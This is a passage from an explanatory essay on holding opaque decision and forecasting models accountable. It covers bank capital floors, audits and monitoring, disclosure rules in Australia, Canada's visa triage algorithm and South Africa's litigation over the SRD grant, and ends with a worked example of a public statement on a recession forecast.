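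Explanations can change people's minds about forecasts without making them better judges of those forecasts. For example, a model might give a 0.7 chance of recession in each of two simulated years, when only the first year has one. A participant who says 0.5 both times has an average squared error of 0.25. If persuasive explanations move her to 0.7 both times, her errors are 0.09 and 0.49, and the average rises to 0.29. If the explanations instead reveal that the second forecast depends on a faulty figure, she might say 0.8 and then 0.4, judging the forecasts better and lowering her average error to 0.10.

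## Which checks can stand in for a full explanation?

An institution that cannot explain a model's outputs can still test the model, limit how much depends on it and let people challenge the results. Bank supervisors have experience with such checks because some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. If a model underestimates those losses, the bank can hold less capital, which saves it money but may leave it with too little if many borrowers stop repaying.

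### Rules that assume someone understands the model

In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a "black box" gives no confidence in a bank's risk estimates if the bank's own staff do not understand it well. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) quote this warning in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. Only a couple of these guidelines mention explainability by name, but it is implicit in many of the provisions.

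Under many of the guidelines, directors should understand a model well enough to challenge it. Developers have to write down its theory, assumptions and logic, and validators who did not build it have to judge whether it is conceptually sound. Under American guidance, staff who use a model should also be able to question its assumptions when an output makes no sense.

The labour ministry's 500-tree model would have trouble meeting these requirements. Its developers could document the data and the training procedure, but they have no theory of the labour market to document. Validators could measure the model's errors but could not say whether its 3,500 yes–no questions make sense together. Someone who found a forecast odd would have no stated assumption to question.

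The rules for credit-risk models require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch regulators have noticed that an AI model's counterintuitive result can be a better estimate than a traditional model's. A supervisor who rejects every surprising result will therefore prevent some mistakes but also lose some improvements.

The guidelines also require more checks for riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

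Supervisors disagree about what to do when a bank buys a model and the supplier keeps the details secret. Under American guidance, the bank can rely more on tests from the outside, such as changing the inputs to see how the output responds. Under Japanese guidance, it can validate the model using the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand a supplier's model must treat it as unfit for purpose.

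### Limits in exchange for explanations

As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a bank that wants to use a complex model could first have to show how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If it is clearly and significantly better, supervisors could allow it even though its explanations fall somewhat short of their standard. How far short they may fall would depend on how risky the model's use is.

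In return, the bank would accept safeguards. It would often test whether the model gives consistent outputs, and outsiders would repeat some of these tests. It would monitor the model in use, check its data more strictly and have people oversee it. Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. If a model could do serious harm to the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a flaw appeared. In practice, the bank would need to keep a simpler model in working order, because a bank will be slow to switch off its only model.

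Testing for consistency matters most for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. If a ministry asks a model twenty times for the chance of a recession and the answers range from 20% to 45%, the ministry should not act on any single answer. Twenty answers of 30% would suggest that the model is consistent, but it could be making the same error every time.

For models that determine a bank's capital, the paper suggests stricter limits. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain risks and loans, or they could set a higher output floor. An output floor is a single percentage that limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement:

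required capital = the larger of (model's figure) and (floor × standard figure)

The standard figure comes from a formula that supervisors prescribe. Suppose it is 100 million, the bank's black box says that 50 million is enough, and the floor is 70%. The bank must then hold 70 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for black boxes, it must hold 85 million. (These percentages are invented. Basel III, the current international standard, already has a floor for traditional models, and the paper proposes a stricter one without giving a number.)

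The capital floor works without anyone knowing why the model gave its answer. Suppose a bank's model gives a figure of 50 million, and the floor, set at 70% of the standard formula's figure, is 70 million. If the bank turns out to need 90 million, the floor leaves it 20 million short instead of 40 million. But if the model was right, the bank has tied up 20 million unnecessarily. The floor also gives no protection if the standard formula's figure is itself far too low. And a bank whose model already gives a figure below the floor saves no capital by making the model more accurate.

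A government could limit how far a black-box forecast moves its own forecast. Suppose a no-change rule forecasts inflation of 3% and the black box forecasts 5%. A central bank that lets the black box move its working forecast by at most one percentage point would plan for 4%. This cap would reduce the damage from a bad forecast, but it would also weaken a correct warning that something unusual was about to happen. That is when the bank would most want a better model than the no-change rule.

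This is a proposal by four authors, and banks don't have to follow it. Some banks and insurers would welcome it, since several at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 also wanted more weight on testing and limits. The proposal does less for customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the guidelines they reviewed do not explicitly cover what a firm owes to the people its models affect, and an output floor gives a refused borrower nothing she can use to contest the refusal.

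### Audits before launch and monitoring afterwards

An independent auditor can check whether a model is as accurate as its makers claim and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The study of audits aimed at conflicts of interest showed that the result depends heavily on choosing the right question.

Even a clean audit only limits how high the error rate is likely to be. Suppose an auditor rechecks 300 randomly chosen benefit decisions and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. In a system that makes a million decisions a year, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 mistakes a year.

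Models bought from suppliers are harder to audit, since the suppliers may refuse to say how the models work or were trained. An audit can also go out of date. Many guidelines on model risk include a procedure for changes to a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself as new data arrive. If the ministry retrains its trees every month, an auditor's report from January may not describe the model in use in June.

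Monitoring after launch can catch problems that did not exist at the time of the audit. Amsterdam had to use its fraud model on real applications and check the results to discover that the model's bias had reversed. But monitoring can be slow. The ministry has to wait a year to find out how wrong its one-year unemployment forecast was, and by then it may have spent the money.

The ministry can check the model's inputs sooner. If benefit claims are higher than in any month of the training data, the ministry knows immediately that the model is forecasting outside the range of that data, and a circuit breaker could switch to the simple formula until someone has investigated. An input check would miss a change in the benefit rules that alters what the claims mean but leaves them within their usual range.

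The ministry also has to decide how large an error should prompt an investigation. Suppose it investigates every monthly error larger than 95% of past errors. Even if the model is working as well as ever, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, if monthly errors are independent. Waiting for two alarms in a row would avoid many needless investigations but delay the response to a real fault by at least a month.

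### Publishing that a system exists

People can challenge an automated decision only if they know a computer was involved. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt, Australia's scheme for averaging welfare recipients' incomes, recommended that government departments say on their websites when they automate decisions and explain in plain language how the process works.

In October 2025, Australia's Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of agencies:

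| What the agency's required public information said | Agencies |
|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| It mentions automated decision-making without confirming that it uses it | 9 |
| Nothing about automated decision-making | 10 |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy or guidelines on when it automates decisions. Some may not automate any, even though they are permitted to. But a person who has just lost a benefit cannot tell from the agency's website whether it automates decisions. All 23 had met the basic duty to publish information about themselves, so a check of whether the required pages existed would have found nothing wrong.

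According to the summary on Mondaq, from 10 December 2026 Australian privacy law requires the organisations it covers to tell the public if software makes important decisions about people or plays a large part in them. Their privacy policies must name the kinds of decision and the kinds of personal information involved. This should make it harder for organisations to justify not disclosing their use of such software, but it does not require them to tell individuals what happened in their own cases.

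Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort temporary visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The department has published its assessment of the system, together with a review by Canada's National Research Council. Before introducing such a system, a department has to fill in a questionnaire about matters such as whether it affects people's rights, uses sensitive data and leaves room for human oversight. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards it needs.

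*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The documents presented the system as transparent, but applicants could not use them to understand their own results. They tried instead to work out the criteria by comparing cases. The documents also described a uniform procedure, while applicants' experiences depended on where they stood in the international system of visas and borders. Waiting for a decision had serious consequences for applicants that the questionnaire did not adequately capture.

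People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and they usually cannot know how much the sorting algorithm affected them. Some of their frustration may be about other parts of the process, such as Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that summarises applications for officers. Immigration lawyers have complained that refusals written with Chinook are generic and seem unconnected to the evidence. The study is therefore better evidence of how little the published documents helped applicants than of whether the algorithm treats them fairly. Auditors or journalists could still use the documents to ask good questions on applicants' behalf.

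### An appeal that can look at new evidence

A South African social grant of 370 rand a month (about $23) led to a court case about what an appeal must allow. The government introduced the grant, called Social Relief of Distress, in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. The social security agency decided who qualified by checking government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and the amount of money going into applicants' bank accounts.

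This system compared records with fixed rules that anyone could read, including an income limit of 624 rand a month. It did not use a learned model, but it still made mistakes that a black box could make, because some of its data were wrong and it treated any deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, points out that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money held for someone else.

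If a woman's sister sent her 1,000 rand to pass on to a landlord, the bank check could put her over the limit. She could appeal, but the regulations barred any evidence she had not provided with her application, and the online form had no place to upload extra documents. The appeal tribunal therefore had little to consider except the records that had led to the refusal. An appeal like this can correct a mistake in applying the rules, but not one in the records.

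In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the North Gauteng High Court declared invalid the database checks, the bank checks and the bar on new evidence. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person, and held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. The government had conceded during the case that the appeal process was too narrow.

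The number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process. But the regulations also lowered the income limit from 595 to 350 rand (a later settlement raised it to 624), so these figures do not show how many eligible people the automated checks excluded.

The government appealed against the judgment. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports both sides' arguments at the hearing on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers said that online checks prevent fraud and let the department reach 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do by hand. They also said that rejected applicants learn the reason and can have the relevant database corrected.

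Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the two organisations that brought the case, told the court that there were a million appeals a month and that 99% failed. He added that some sources put the share of applicants wrongly excluded as high as 33%. The high failure rate could mean that most refusals were right. But only 10,000 appeals succeed each month at that rate, so if more than 1% come from people whom the agency wrongly refused, some justified appeals must fail. If the share were 5%, at least 40,000 justified appeals would fail every month. The agency could find out how many do by having caseworkers recheck a random sample of failed appeals with any new evidence that people could provide.

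The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support requires individual, intelligible reasons. Reasons would help the woman with the 1,000 rand see what had gone wrong, but she would also need someone to look at her sister's message about the rent.

The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment after the hearing and could still overturn the High Court's ruling. The social development department has since told parliament that it cannot finalise its policy on basic income support until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

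### An official who answers for the decision

When several organisations run a system together, each can leave it to another to defend the result. A North Gauteng High Court judge said South Africa's social development department and social security agency had abdicated their responsibilities in a case by failing to answer it fully and leaving that to the Treasury.

Naming a responsible official gives the public someone to question and gives staff someone who can order them to stop using a model. International standards for banks similarly make directors and senior managers responsible for understanding the limitations of the models that set the bank's capital. But a signature doesn't show that the official thought about the decision, and someone with 200 risk scores to approve in an afternoon may sign them all without considering each one.

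Records of how often an official overrules the model can help show whether the official is checking its predictions. Someone who has never overruled it in 10,000 cases is probably not checking much, unless the model is almost perfect. An official who overrules it often may be replacing good predictions with prejudice. To find out whether overruling improves decisions, somebody has to compare the outcomes of cases where the official and the model disagreed. The official also needs the authority to overrule the model, or else the public will be questioning someone who can't change the decision.

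### A public statement about a recession forecast

For a forecast about the whole economy, a government could bring several of these checks together in a short public statement. Suppose a finance ministry's black box gives a 30% chance of a recession, and acting would cost 2 billion, as in the earlier example of costs and losses. The ministry's statement might answer citizens' questions like this (the figures, dates and minister are invented):

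| A citizen's question | The ministry's answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly are you predicting? | We put the chance of a recession in the next 12 months at 30%. By a recession we mean that the economy shrinks for two quarters in a row. It is more likely that this will not happen. |
| How wrong has the model been before? | We tested it on 40 past years, using only data available at the time. Its average squared error was 0.09, where 0 is perfect. A simple rule that gave a 12.5% chance every year scored 0.11. There were five recessions, and the model gave one of them a chance of only 5%. Five recessions are too few to prove that it is better than the simple rule. |
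| Has anything like this happened before? | The forecast draws most heavily on 1990 and 2001, when firms also stopped hiring after interest rates had risen. It draws very little on 2008. |
| What don't you know? | We cannot give a short, true reason why the model's figure is 30% and not 25%. A second model with a similar record gives 22%. Neither model's data include a year under the new benefit rules. |
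| What are you going to do? | From 1 April we will pay part of the wages of staff whom struggling firms keep on. This will cost 2 billion whether or not a recession comes. |
| How do you know that will help? | An outside study compared firms that received such payments in an earlier recession with similar firms that did not. From its results, we estimate that our scheme would avert losses of about 10 billion in a recession, and possibly as little as 7 billion or as much as 13 billion. The study did not use our forecasting model. |
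| Who decided this? | Finance minister Ana Ruiz decided it on 15 January. She will answer questions about it in parliament on 3 February. |
| What would change your mind? | We will cancel the payments if the March forecast is below 20%, or if new evidence shows that they would avert less than 6.7 billion. Anyone can send us evidence until 1 March, and we will publish it with our replies. |

The 20% in the last row is the threshold from the earlier example. The other figure comes from the same rule. With a 30% chance of a recession, the loss averted must be more than 2 billion / 0.3, or about 6.7 billion.

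A critic can use the same rule with the ministry's less favourable figures. If the second model's 22% is right and the scheme averts only 7 billion, the expected saving is 0.22 × 7, or 1.54 billion, which is less than the scheme costs. Without saying anything false, the ministry could have made the scheme look much safer by leaving out the second model and giving only the middle estimate of 10 billion.

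People will probably remember the answer about 1990 and 2001 best, but it gives them the least reason to believe the forecast, because the ministry could have named the years its model drew on even if the model had failed every test. The answer is still useful to anyone who knows why those years were different and could send in that evidence before 1 March.

A citizen might also ask why the money should go to firms and not directly to people who lose their jobs. The statement doesn't answer this question, and no test of the forecasting model could. Ruiz would have to justify that choice in parliament.
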